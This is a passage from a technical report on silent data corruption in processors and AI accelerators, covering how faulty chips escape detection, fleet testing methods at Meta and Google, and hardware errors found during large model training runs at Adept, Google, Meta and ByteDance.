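When the faulty core both encrypts and decrypts the data, it makes the same error twice, and the two errors cancel. The encryption error remains if a healthy core does the decrypting.

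This is why self-checking on the same core could not find the fault. The faulty core would always pass the obvious test of an encryption routine, which is to encrypt some data, decrypt it and compare the result with the original. Encrypting the same data twice and comparing the outputs would also miss the fault, because both would be wrong in the same way. A stored checksum (a short number calculated from the data that will almost certainly change if the data change) would still match if the faulty core did the decrypting, because that core would recover the original data.

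All of these checks compare one result from the faulty core with another. Finding the error requires a result from a different core or from a table of known correct answers. Google suggests encrypting on one CPU and decrypting on another. It recommends checking encryption and key generation on every use if the overhead is acceptable, and otherwise checking a sample.

A fault like this could also cause damage long after the error itself. The same core can still read the data, so the problem appears only when the operating system moves the program to another core or another machine needs the data. Replacing the bad processor, which is the usual remedy, would remove the only core that could read the data back.

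The frequency of such faults matters because repeating a calculation on the same chip is one of the less demanding ways to check it. Mitra and colleagues conclude that a defective chip repeating its mistake is not a major concern in complex chips, because the internal state has usually changed by the second run. Programmers can improve the odds of catching an error by having the second run reach the same result in a different way.

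The AES core and core 59 are well-known exceptions whose faults repeat exactly. They show that a chip can be consistently wrong, so agreement between two runs on one chip is weaker evidence of a correct result than agreement between two chips. They don't show that exact repetition is common, because faults that repeat exactly are also much easier to diagnose and write up.

### What decides how far an error travels

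Many wrong results have no effect. Bacon gives the example of a fault that corrupts data in a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, but the processor discards the data before using it again. Other errors affect one answer to one user. If a program writes an error to storage, it can affect everyone who reads the data until somebody repairs it. Bacon therefore distinguishes transient corruption in reads from durable corruption in writes. Google advises its cloud users to take particular care when writing data, to keep replicas and make sure that their checksums match, and to consider reading two replicas instead of one.

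Copying data can spread an error or help contain it, depending on when the error occurs. If a core miscalculates a value before the system copies it, every replica receives the same wrong value, and comparing the replicas won't reveal the error. If the error occurs later, while one machine is processing its own replica, the other replicas remain correct. A checksum likewise protects data only after a program calculates the checksum, so if the value is already wrong, the checksum will match the wrong value.

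Spanner, the Google database that Bacon works on, is designed to protect data with a checksum from end to end. Bacon concedes that this is never fully possible, for the same reason that ECC cannot protect a multiplication. The operation changes the data, so the old checksum no longer applies.

Wrong values do the most damage when software uses them to decide what to do with other data. Spanner stores its tables in layers, and each layer has a short summary of the range of entries in it. If the summary is wrong, a query can skip the whole layer, much as Facebook's workers skipped whole files. An error in an encryption key can make everything encrypted with that key unreadable. Bacon describes such items as small but with a high "blast radius", and Spanner's engineers have given them extra checksums. Mitra and colleagues list corrupted keys and metadata (data that describe other data) as one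 form of what they call damage amplification. Distributed computing is another, because a defective chip in one machine can corrupt calculations on others.

Comparing results from different machines is the best protection against such errors. Spanner, for example, generally keeps replicas of each database in at least three data centres that are far apart, and by default an audit compares them once a week. If one replica differs from the rest, an operator destroys the corrupted part and the system rebuilds it from the others. However, an error can stay in the database for up to a week before the audit finds it.

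The audit sometimes misses an error. Replicas may arrange the same data differently, so the audit compares the rows a user would see at one chosen moment instead of comparing the replicas bit by bit. Suppose a core corrupts a value in one replica on Monday and an ordinary update replaces it on Wednesday. An audit of the database as of Thursday will find no difference. But anyone who read that replica on Tuesday may have received the wrong value and used it in another calculation, which the audit doesn't cover. Spanner also keeps old versions of its data, so a query about Tuesday can still return the wrong value.

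### Why the published cases are the conspicuous ones

Most of these faults were discovered because files went missing, live data was lost, or encrypted data came back as gibberish. Meta acknowledges that silent errors can go unnoticed for long periods unless they produce significant deviations. The published cases are good evidence of how an error can spread through a service, but they can't show how often one spreads unnoticed. This matters for judging a datapath trojan, because its designer could choose to avoid errors that cause visible failures such as missing files.

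Some faults are found only because a service checks its own results. On one large Google platform, Mitra and colleagues found that checks built into critical services identified 10 percent of the defective machines. Fleet tests and crash analysis had missed these machines. Few services have such checks because they take a lot of programming work. A service without them might have kept using the same machines.

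Whether anyone notices hardware corruption also depends on the quality of the software. Bacon argues that in a program with many bugs, the corruption will stay below the "noise floor", even in a very large fleet. An engineer who sees an odd result in such a program will reasonably suspect the program. Spanner is unusual because its software is highly reliable and an engineer investigates every crash of a production server. Its engineers first suspected hardware when they saw a growing number of crashes that had nothing in common except the machine they happened on.

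Even engineers who know about silent corruption can confuse hardware errors with software bugs, and knowing about it can make the confusion worse. According to Bacon, engineers who have spent days tracing a failure to a transient hardware error are less willing to investigate the next failure until it has happened several times. They can then miss software bugs. Spanner has had bugs in production because its engineers attributed a very rare failure to silent data corruption.

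## How long a faulty chip runs before anyone notices

Most of the faults described so far were found because somebody noticed lost or garbled data. Operators can also search for faulty chips before that happens by testing their machines repeatedly. Detection latency is the time from a chip's first wrong result to the moment its operator identifies it as faulty. Logs don't show this time, because a silent error leaves no record of when it occurred. But we can estimate it roughly, because Meta and Google have published how they test, how long a round of testing takes and what share of the known faults each method finds.

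### From the design to the data centre

Dixit and colleagues describe six stages of testing for the chips in Meta's servers. They don't say how long the factory stage takes, so the factory figure below comes from Mitra and colleagues.

| Stage | What engineers test | Time allowed | What a fault leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Simulated models of the chip | Months to a couple of years | A change to the design |
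| Validation | The first physical samples | Weeks to months | Usually a new version of the chip |
| Factory | Every chip | Minutes per chip | Remanufacture or a new version |
| Integrator | Assembled racks of servers | A few days to a week | Reassembly of the rack |
| Intake | Racks connected to the data centre's network | A few hours to a couple of days | A search through hardware, network and software |
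| Fleet | Servers in use | No fixed end | A wider search, and lost working time |

Finding a fault becomes more expensive as a chip moves from design to production. During design, engineers work with a few simulated models and can inspect internal signals that nobody can see in a finished chip. By the validation stage, the company has paid to fabricate samples, and correcting a mistake means fabricating them again. At the factory, there are millions of devices to test instead of a few. One extra minute of testing on each of a million chips adds up to almost two years of machine time.

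The integrator, a company that assembles servers into racks, tests many kinds of device working together, so a failure no longer shows which chip is at fault. At intake, the operator adds its own network, operating system and applications, any of which could also be the cause. Once a server is in use, testing takes time away from its normal work.

The first two stages can't find a manufacturing defect in a particular chip because they take place before the chip is made. A defective chip therefore gets minutes of testing at the factory and at most a week or two more before it goes into service, where it may stay for years. Historically, each of Meta's processors got only a few hours of testing at intake. After that, engineers expected the server's health monitoring to reveal any fault, but a silent fault produces no error that the monitoring can detect.

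### Fleetscanner

Of Meta's two test systems, Fleetscanner tests machines already out of service for maintenance. Engineers drain a server, moving its work to other machines, before they upgrade its firmware or operating system, repair it or prepare it for a different job. Fleetscanner detects when a machine enters or leaves maintenance, runs tests chosen for the type of machine and the time available, and compares the results with known correct values. Machines that fail go to a quarantine pool for investigation.

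Fleetscanner tests servers during interruptions that would happen anyway, because draining a server just to test it would be expensive. Over roughly three years, it ran about 68 million tests totaling about 4 billion seconds, or about a minute per test.

Maintenance sets the testing schedule, so some machines get tested much more than others. Dixit and colleagues reported in 2022 that Fleetscanner needed five to six months to cover roughly the whole fleet. By 2025 it covered the fleet every 45 to 60 days, according to Meta, which still considers that too slow for some silent errors.

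### Ripple

The other system, Ripple, tests servers while they do their normal work. According to the 2022 account, each test lasts at most a few hundred milliseconds. Ripple ran about 2.5 billion tests a month, which took about 100 million seconds in total, an average of 40 milliseconds each. In a fleet of a million servers, each server would get about 2,500 tests a month, lasting less than two minutes in total.

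A badly designed test running beside live work could slow or disrupt services across the fleet. Before using Ripple widely, Meta ran each type of workload with and without the tests and measured the slowdown. Engineers can change which tests run, how many cores they use and which workloads they run beside, and they reduce testing when a workload needs more of the machine.

For the family of CPU defects discussed earlier, Ripple and Fleetscanner could both find the same 70 percent of the faults that Meta detected. Ripple took about 15 days to find them, while Fleetscanner took five to six months.

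Ripple's speed probably comes from reaching every server within days, while Fleetscanner has to wait for each server's next maintenance. More testing doesn't seem to explain the difference. If Fleetscanner's 4 billion seconds of testing were spread evenly over three years, it used about 110 million seconds a month, slightly more than Ripple.

Ripple missed the 23 percent of faults that only Fleetscanner found because Meta had to make Ripple's tests short and unobtrusive enough to run alongside live work, which reduced their coverage. Ripple alone found another 7 percent. According to Dixit and colleagues, some faults appear when a processor switches frequently between test instructions and ordinary work, which doesn't happen during a long uninterrupted test. More hours of Fleetscanner testing would not have found these faults. The split also varies between types of defect, so these percentages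 may not apply to other chips.

### Testing without knowing the defect

Meta's engineers write many of their tests to match defects they have already seen. *SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system of the same name that generates tests without assuming what the defect will be. The system is based on fuzzing, a method of testing software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. When an input makes the software run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it, changes it slightly and tries again.

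Google can't tell which of a processor's circuits an input reaches, because the chipmaker keeps the design secret. It therefore fuzzes a stand-in, such as a program that emulates a processor. Google assumes that an input that reaches an unusual part of the emulator is also likely to make a real processor do something unusual.

SiliFuzz turns each useful input into a program that is typically less than 100 bytes long and runs in microseconds. It runs the program on every type of processor in Google's fleet to record the correct result, and keeps the program only if the result is the same on all of them. In 2021 there were about 500,000 of these programs. On a server in normal use, Google's scheduling software reserves four logical cores for up to two minutes, runs a random selection of the programs and compares the results with the recorded ones. Later runs use other cores until all have been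 tested.

Google's other tools had not identified about 45 percent of the faulty machines that SiliFuzz found. Some machines failed almost immediately, but others ran SiliFuzz for days of processor time before the first failure, which is much longer in calendar time. A full run uses four cores for two minutes, or eight minutes of processor time, so a day of processor time takes 180 runs. Google hasn't published how often its servers run SiliFuzz, but at one run a day, 180 runs would take about six months. Serebryany and colleagues also count a machine as defective only if the same problem recurs on the same cores over several days, which adds to the delay and leaves out faults that don't recur.

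SiliFuzz's programs may be too short to trigger many defects. Vavelidou and colleagues ran SiliFuzz and their own longer test programs, which had added checks, for equal time on each server. SiliFuzz detected 42 defective servers, and the longer programs detected 71.

### Looking for patterns in crashes

A defective chip that corrupts data will often crash programs too, and operators can use the crashes to find it. Meta's Hardware Sentinel does this without running tests, by analysing exceptions. A processor raises an exception when a program attempts something impossible, such as reading from an address that doesn't exist. Software bugs cause most exceptions, but a bug should cause them on any core that runs the program. If the exceptions keep occurring on only one core, that core is probably faulty. Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms its testing-based methods by 41 percent, presumably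 in the number of faulty machines found.

Google applies a similar rule to crashes of the operating system's kernel, and Mitra and colleagues give example thresholds. A core becomes a suspect if its machine has at least five kernel crashes within 30 days, with at least 80 percent of them on that core and the crashes spread over at least three different functions. The last condition excludes software bugs, which tend to crash the same function repeatedly. Further testing confirmed that over 70 percent of the suspects corrupted data. Fewer than 10 percent showed no corruption, and the rest remained uncertain.

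On the large Google platform mentioned earlier, tests caught 12 percent of the defective machines before their first workload, and routine tests in service caught another 29 percent. Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events caught 49 percent, and the services' own checks caught the last 10 percent. So 59 percent of the defective machines passed all the routine testing, and Google found them only because they disrupted real work or produced results that failed a check.

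This way of finding faults works only when a fault has noticeable effects. A core that returned slightly wrong numbers but never a wrong address would cause no unusual exceptions, so Hardware Sentinel and Google's rule would both miss it, however long they ran. Meta says it uses all three of its methods on both AI and other servers, but also notes that accelerators provide less information about their internal state than CPUs do.

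### Six months of correct answers

In the Meta experiment mentioned earlier, engineers ran the same sequence of computations on one device once a day. The device gave correct results for six months before it first failed, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that it had degraded over time.

A single device can't quite prove this, because a defect that had been there all along and caused an error in about one run in 180 would have had a 37 percent chance of causing none in the first 180 runs. When Vavelidou and colleagues repeatedly ran the same program with the same inputs on a server known to be defective, the first error sometimes appeared within seconds and sometimes took nearly an hour.

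About 180 correct results in a row did not guarantee that the next would be correct, whether the device wore out or had been faulty all along and passed by chance. A passed test shows that the chip computed those operations correctly, under those conditions, on that day. To know whether the chip still works, an operator has to test it again, and the expected delay before finding a fault depends on how often the operator tests.

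### The expected delay

Suppose an operator tests every machine once every T days, and a fault appears at a random moment. On average, the next test is T/2 days away. Suppose also that each test has the same probability c of catching the fault, whatever happened in earlier tests. It then takes 1/c tests on average to catch it. The first of them comes after T/2 days and each of the others adds T days, so

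mean detection latency = T/2 + T × (1/c − 1) = T × (1/c − 1/2).

With c = 0.5, an operator who tests every 180 days takes 270 days on average to find a fault, and one who tests every 15 days takes 22.5. These testing intervals are close to the times Fleetscanner and Ripple, respectively, took in 2022 to find their shared faults. The 60-day column below is close to Fleetscanner's interval in 2025.

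| Chance that one test catches the fault | T = 180 days | T = 60 days | T = 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 30 days | 7.5 days |
| 0.5 | 270 days | 90 days | 22.5 days |
| 0.1 | 4.7 years | 570 days | 143 days |
| 0.01 | 49 years | 16 years | 4.1 years |
| 0 | Never | Never | Never |

Testing twelve times as often cuts the mean delay to a twelfth if the shorter tests are just as likely to catch the fault. If they are much less sensitive, the operator may gain nothing. A test that runs every 180 days and has a 50% chance of catching the fault (c = 0.5) gives a mean delay of 270 days, while one that runs every 15 days with c = 0.05 gives 293 days.

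The published figures don't include the chance that a single test catches a faulty chip, but it could easily be very small for a test that isn't aimed at the defect. Google's median corrupting CPU gave one wrong output in about 51 days of checking, over a large number of different tests. If errors arrived at random at that rate, a one-hour test would catch such a chip about once in 1,200 attempts. An operator who ran the test every 15 days would need 50 years on average to catch it. In practice, operators catch faulty chips much sooner, partly because some chips err far more often than the median and partly because engineers choose tests that match known defects.

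Irregular testing also lengthens the delay. Suppose half the gaps between tests last 30 days and the other half 330 days, so the average is still 180. A fault that appears at a random moment will probably fall in a long gap, because the long gaps cover most of the time. The average wait until the next test is then about 153 days, compared with 90 if the tests were evenly spaced. This applies particularly to Fleetscanner, which tests some machines much more often than others.

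### When repeating the test does not help

The formula assumes that each test is an independent chance to catch the fault. If a processor multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but 3 by 4 incorrectly, a test that only multiplies 3 by 5 has c = 0 and will pass every time, even if the operator runs it every day for the life of the chip.

Even a test that uses the right operands may miss a faulty chip. Vavelidou and colleagues wrote short loops using operands that had already produced errors. They ran these loops for 100 hours on every core of 14 defective servers, and 12 of the servers made no errors during the tests. A short loop keeps returning the processor to much the same state, so repeating it more adds little.

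Test conditions can also hide a fault repeatedly. If a fault appears only on a hot chip, and the operator always runs the test just after moving the work off the machine, the chip may be too cool every time. The results are then not independent, because the same condition hides the fault in each test. Meta's out-of-production tests run at different temperatures and voltages, which should reduce this problem.

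Tests for accelerators also miss many defective chips. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues report that the usual short synthetic tests missed over 60 percent of defective GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. A missed GPU may have a c of zero or just a very low one. Running the same tests more often would help only if c is above zero, and perhaps not by much.

An average value of c can hide differences between faults. Suppose half of all faults have c = 1 and the other half have c = 0. The average is 0.5, so the formula gives a mean latency of 270 days when tests run every 180 days. But the operator would find half the faults after an average of 90 days and never find the rest. The records would show a mean latency of 90 days and no sign of the undetected faults.

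Mitra and colleagues describe being misled in this way. Google's tests often seemed comprehensive because they found fewer and fewer defective chips over time, but when the engineers tried additional tests, they found many more. A fixed set of tests will always find fewer chips as the operator removes the ones it can detect, regardless of how many others remain. Someone building a datapath trojan would aim for a c close to zero.

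### The published times

"Detection" means several different things in published accounts, so the table separates the time until a fault has a visible effect, the time to find the faulty machine and the time to find the cause.

| What happened | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **First symptom** | | |
| Wrong value leads to a crash, hang or failed check | Can be billions of clock cycles | Mitra and colleagues |
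| Device fails a computation repeated daily | 6 months | Dixit and colleagues |
| Wrong gradients visibly affect a training run | Weeks or months | Meta |
| **Finding the machine** | | |
| Fleetscanner covers the fleet, 2022 | 5 to 6 months | Dixit and colleagues |
| Fleetscanner covers the fleet, 2025 | 45 to 60 days | Meta |
| Ripple finds the faults it shares with Fleetscanner, 2022 | About 15 days | Dixit and colleagues |
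| Ripple covers the fleet, 2025 | Days | Meta |
| SiliFuzz gets its first failure on a faulty machine | Almost none to days of processor time | Serebryany and colleagues |
| **Finding the cause** | | |
| Engineers test a quarantined machine | Usually weeks | Serebryany and colleagues |
| Engineers debug an application failure | Can be months | Dixit and colleagues |
| Engineers diagnose a returned chip | Several months, often without success | Mitra and colleagues |

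A billion clock cycles take only a third of a second at 3 gigahertz, but that is a lot of cycles for an engineer to search for the one that went wrong. Diagnosing the cause takes longest, but it matters less for limiting the damage because an operator can remove a suspect machine without knowing what is wrong with it. At Google, quarantine takes weeks because engineers have to repeat the tests at different combinations of frequency, voltage and temperature.

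None of these times measures how long a typical faulty chip runs before it is detected. The coverage times for Fleetscanner and Ripple measure how long it takes to test the fleet, not how long each faulty machine had been making errors. SiliFuzz's times leave out the gaps between runs. Meta's six-month experiment comes closest to measuring detection latency. The engineers ran the computation every day, so they learned of the failure within about a day of its first appearance in that test, but the device could have been getting other computations wrong for months.

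An operator could try to date a fault from the last test the machine passed. That works only if the test would have caught the fault, and the probability that it would have, c, is uncertain.

Dixit and colleagues address latency most directly, writing that without faster detection, applications can be exposed to silent corruption for months. This is consistent with the 270 days the formula gives for tests run every 180 days, but it is a general judgement from experience, and they give no distribution of times to support it.

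### Faults that nobody finds

All of these times come from faults that somebody eventually found. A chip that corrupts data for four years and is then recycled without failing a test never appears in the record. The missing faults are mostly the ones that would have taken longest to find, so the observed times are biased short.

The bias could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator tests every 60 days and each faulty chip stays in service for three years after its fault appears. Half the faults are easy to detect, with c = 0.9, and half are hard, with c = 0.01. The operator will find nearly all the easy faults, after about 37 days on average, but only 17 percent of the hard ones. The mean time to detection for all the faults it finds is 106 days. If every chip stayed in service until a test caught its fault, the mean would be over eight years.

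Research on defective machines has the same bias, because researchers usually have to start with machines that existing tests or crash analysis have flagged. Vavelidou and colleagues acknowledge this about their 3,000 servers and point out that earlier studies of large fleets drew on similar groups. Their new tests found faults that older checks had missed, but only on servers that were already suspect. The sample would not have included a server whose only defect had never caused a failed test or a suspicious crash.

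## Silent corruption found during large AI training runs

Engineers training a large model monitor the loss at every step, and usually the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. They also save checkpoints, copies of the model and the optimizer's running averages, so they can repeat earlier steps. Since 2023, several AI developers have described silent corruption in training. They usually found it because a number looked wrong or the job crashed, and confirmed it by repeating the calculation and getting a different result.

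### Adept's changing loss values

The earliest of these accounts comes from Adept, a start-up that trained its own models on large numbers of accelerators. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes a run in which the loss suddenly became NaN. The engineers restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines. The loss followed the same curve, but the NaN came at a different step. This was suspicious, but it didn't prove a hardware fault, because two healthy runs of the same job usually differ slightly.

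Healthy accelerators can produce different results for the same sum because of rounding. They add long lists of numbers in parallel, so the order of the additions can vary, and the order can change the result. For example, the bfloat16 format has no number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258.

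Adept's engineers then restarted the job in a deterministic mode, in which healthy hardware must produce exactly the same bits every time. This allowed them to use deterministic replay, which means running the same computation again and treating any difference as a sign of a fault. The loss values now matched exactly up to the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. One later run produced no NaN, only a loss slightly different from that of all the previous runs. The difference was too small to notice on a graph, and the ECC error counters showed nothing unusual.

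To find the faulty machine, the engineers ran a separate copy of the deterministic job on every node and waited for one to produce a different result. One did within 1,000 seconds. They replaced it, and the training job then ran for weeks without a NaN. Elsen and colleagues found more errors later, when they began comparing the machines' copies of the model during training, but they don't name the type of accelerator or give a total number of incidents. They wondered whether such errors had also occurred in their earlier runs, and they probably had no way to find out.

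In their experience, a machine that is going to make an error usually does so within 1,000 seconds and almost never after 10,000. That may be true only of the faults they could find. The median defective accelerator at Google gave one wrong output in about 45 days of checking, so a 10,000-second test would catch such a chip only about once in 400 attempts.

### Google's estimate and Meta's count

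Three months after Adept's account, Google published *Gemini* (2023), its first technical report on the Gemini models. Google had trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on a large fleet of its own TPUv4 accelerators (tensor processing units) in several data centres. It called silent corruption extremely rare, but at this scale it expected an event to affect training every week or two. It did not publish how many events actually occurred, how many chips it used or how long any fault had been active.

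Google's engineers used deterministic replay to isolate wrong computations and ran scanners on idle machines to find bad chips. They also kept spare chips ready in each group of 4,096. After a hardware failure, the job recovered from another copy of the model held in memory, which was much faster than loading a checkpoint from storage. This may not help after silent corruption, because a wrong gradient changes every copy of the model in the same way. The engineers would then need a copy from before the error.

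In 2024, Meta published a count of interruptions to the training of Llama 3 405B, which ran on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. There were 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), by Ma, Pei and colleagues, notes that Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions, or 1.4 percent, to silent corruption. Tom's Hardware reports that only three incidents of any kind needed significant manual work, so automated systems must have handled at least three of the six.

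Six interruptions in 54 days is one every nine days, which fits Google's estimate of one every week or two. But with only six interruptions, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every four days to one every 25 days, assuming they came at random.

The two figures also measure different things. Google estimated how often silent corruption would affect training, while Meta counted the job interruptions it attributed to silent corruption. Meta's count of six excludes wrong results that didn't stop the job, and one faulty GPU could have caused several of the interruptions. The rates per chip may differ too. Meta had one interruption per 147,000 GPU-days, or about 400 years of work by a single GPU. Google's rate can't be calculated without the number of chips. If Google used twice as many chips as Meta, the same interval between events would mean half the rate per chip.

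Later writers have sometimes blurred this difference. Zheng and colleagues, for example, write that Google "observes" an event every one to two weeks, although Google said only that it expected one.

Meta's count is also lower than the earlier rough estimate of one wrong output every three days in a cluster of this size, or 18 in 54 days. Meta may have removed most of its faulty GPUs before training, or most wrong outputs may not have interrupted the job. A count of interruptions can't distinguish between these explanations.

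### How Google replayed suspicious steps

Google's report on a later family of models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), contains measurements from an actual training run. Google trained these models on several groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips across multiple data centres. On its earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find a machine with silent errors. The job stood idle while they searched, and they then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupt.

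The system that trained Gemini 2.5 immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. It then compared checksums of each chip's intermediate results to find where the error had started, and removed the faulty chip from the job. Google says that within a few minutes this process identified chips that had started to make intermittent errors.

The system replayed about 0.25 percent of all steps, and 6 percent of those replays confirmed a hardware fault. That is 0.015 percent of all steps, or about one in 6,700. Google hasn't published the total number of steps, but at these rates a run of 100,000 would have had about 250 replays, 15 of which would have confirmed a fault. There may have been fewer faulty chips than faulty steps, because a single chip could have spoiled several steps before the system removed it.

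At this rate, confirmed corruption was probably more common than the one event every week or two that Google had expected in 2023. It would have occurred only once a week if each training step took about 90 seconds, which would be unusually slow. This doesn't show that the newer chips were less reliable, because the chips were different and there may have been more of them. A system that checks every suspicious step will also find events that engineers would previously have missed or attributed to something else.

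Most of the replays found no fault, but they added little overhead because only 0.25 percent of steps were replayed. Google could therefore investigate fairly weak signs of trouble. Six percent of alarms turned out to be real, but this figure can't be used to estimate what share of corrupted steps raised an alarm.

A step that looks normal doesn't trigger a replay, even if its arithmetic is wrong, so the "few minutes" can start only when a chip makes an error large enough to show in the metrics. Suppose a chip corrupts a low bit in one gradient each day for a month and then flips a high exponent bit. The metrics jump, the replay identifies the chip within minutes, and Google records a quick detection, even though the chip had already been making errors for a month.

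In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial errors into small language models and found that some errors with little immediate effect on the loss did the most lasting damage.

Replay on the same chip can also miss a fault that repeats exactly, like the encryption fault described earlier. Google does not say whether its replay moves the work to different chips. If the work stays on the same chips, a few of the 94 percent of replays that found no fault may have missed real corruption.

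### ByteDance's defective GPUs

ByteDance has published the most detailed set of confirmed cases. By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper for a July 2026 conference, the company's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, had found 40 defective GPUs in production. The paper also gives 40 as the number of incidents. It doesn't give the type of GPU, the size of the cluster or the period covered, so the number can't be turned into a rate.

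A much larger figure from ByteDance, 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months, is not a count of silent corruption, although Zheng and colleagues mention it alongside Google's and Meta's figures for silent corruption. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) uses "implicit failures" for any fault without a clear signal, including jobs that hang, slow down or train in unexpected ways. Silent corruption is only one possible cause of these faults.

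The researchers studied 23 of the defective GPUs closely. Ten had failed numerical checks in offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted live training. Some caused crashes. One made an error while assigning pieces of text to parts of a model, and the program crashed later at a line where two sizes no longer matched. The error message pointed to correct code. Engineers usually suspected the software first and often spent days or weeks investigating it before considering the hardware.

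Other faults caused a sudden rise in the loss. In one case, ByteDance ran the same job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, was normal in runs 3 and 4, and spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps from before. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They stopped training, took the machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

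Zheng and colleagues also report when each confirmed fault first appeared. They found 25 percent in tests before deployment, another 25 percent within two months of deployment, 10 percent within six months, and 40 percent after around a year. They conclude that GPUs wear out in ways that cause silent errors. The dates alone don't establish this, because a fault could have been present from the start and gone unnoticed for a year. But wear is more likely given that a faulty GPU's error rate also tended to rise over time and the manufacturer's analysis pointed to gradual changes in electrical resistance.

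Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They confirmed that some had been healthy at first and began to fail after use in training. The provider can test a machine only when no customer is using it, so a machine that starts making errors during a months-long training run could continue until the customer gives it back. The date of the first wrong result remains unknown for both ByteDance and the cloud provider.

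### How ByteDance confirms a fault

SDCHunter compares different GPUs doing the same work. When training behaves oddly, the system goes back to the latest checkpoint, divides the copies of the model into two halves, and gives both halves the same data, so corresponding results should match exactly. To save time, it compares only short fingerprints of the results that pass from one stage of the model to the next. If two results differ, a third copy on spare machines can settle which is right.

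The engineers then remove the group of machines that disagreed and restart the job on the others. This takes less than an hour and repeats fewer than 100 steps. They identify the faulty GPU offline in less than another hour by comparing results layer by layer. Diagnosis used to take several days. Because the comparison is between different GPUs, it can also catch a fault that produces the same error every time on one of them.

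All of this depends on deterministic training, which ByteDance keeps switched on throughout a run. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference in step time of less than 0.01 percent and a 70 percent reduction in debugging time. Communication software normally adds up gradients in a different order when a network link fails or slows down, so ByteDance had to make the order constant. Repeating a job on a smaller cluster doesn't work well, because the software then divides the work differently. In one test, changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

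Even an exact replay may have to run many times to reproduce an error. Among the confirmed GPUs, the share of replays that reproduced the error ranged from 100 percent to 0.000001 percent, or one in 100 million. The lowest figure presumably comes from repeating short pieces of the calculation, since nobody could repeat a whole training step that often.

Like Google's system, SDCHunter starts during live training only after something has visibly gone wrong. ByteDance would like to check every step, but computing the fingerprints that often still adds too much overhead.

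### Meta's Prometheus cluster

In October 2026, Meta described the reliability of Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio, where it trained its Muse Wonder models. The cluster already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026). ServerNews reports that the cluster initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. Meta cut this to about 11 within a year and is aiming for two.

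These figures cover almost any failure that forces the job to stop and return to a checkpoint. Neither outlet gives a separate number for silent corruption. If it caused 1.4 percent of the interruptions, as in the Llama 3 run, it would interrupt each group of 8,000 GPUs about once every six days, but there is no good reason to assume the share stayed the same. Much of Meta's work on Prometheus dealt with problems such as unreliable links between GPUs.

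A wrong result that never stops the job doesn't count as an interruption, so the 99 percent reduction doesn't show that silent corruption has become rarer. Some of the protections work only for visible failures. Meta keeps eight of every 72 GPUs as spares, but the system can use a spare only after it detects that a GPU has failed. When a failure affects one copy of the model, the other copies continue and repeat the affected step, but a silent error would not trigger this.

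### Why the counts depend on how developers looked

The developers counted faults at different points, so the published figures do not form a single series.

| Run or fleet | Hardware | Published figure | What put a fault in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, 2023 | Unnamed accelerators | No total | A NaN or a difference between results that should match |
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | TPUv4 | One event expected every week or two | Nothing, since this is an estimate |
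| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 H100 GPUs | 6 interruptions in 54 days | The job stopped and Meta blamed silent corruption |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | TPUv5p | About 0.015% of steps | The metrics looked suspicious and a replay confirmed a fault |
| ByteDance, 2026 | Unnamed GPUs | 40 GPUs | Training went wrong or a test failed, and ByteDance confirmed a fault |
| Prometheus, 2026 | GB200 and GB300 GPUs | No separate figure | Not applicable |

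ByteDance's data show how much the number of defective GPUs found can depend on the detection method. Zheng and colleagues tried other methods on the GPUs they had confirmed as defective. Watching the loss and gradient norm caught 25 percent of them, and Meta's Hardware Sentinel caught 17.5 percent. Among the other methods fast enough for real training, the best caught half. At those rates, these methods would have found 10, 7 and 20 of the 40 GPUs.

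SDCHunter's 100 percent score in this comparison is weak evidence that it finds every faulty GPU. The list of confirmed GPUs apparently consists of the ones SDCHunter had identified, so it would leave out any that SDCHunter missed.

A developer that doesn't look for silent corruption could easily report none. In the ByteDance case with ten repeated runs, the third run was normal. Engineers in a hurry might have continued from that run and recorded the earlier spikes as training instability. Without deterministic replay, they would have had little reason to suspect the hardware, and the defective GPU would have stayed in the cluster.

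A smaller run could also have no incidents by chance. At Llama 3's rate, a run on 2,000 GPUs for 54 days would average 0.7 interruptions from silent corruption and have a 48 percent chance of none.

A report of no incidents is more informative if the developer has tested its detection system by deliberately inserting errors. When Zheng and colleagues did this, SDCHunter caught 91 percent of the inserted errors, while monitoring the training loss alone caught 16 percent. A developer that monitored only the loss and found nothing would therefore have learned very little about how often its chips made errors.

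## What faulty chips do to a model in training

Researchers have two ways to study how arithmetic errors affect a model in training. Some train models on machines known to be defective, where the errors are real but nobody controls when or where they occur. Others use fault injection, which means inserting artificial errors into a computation. They can choose the place, time and size of each error, but a real chip may not fail in the same way.

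### Training on 15 faulty nodes

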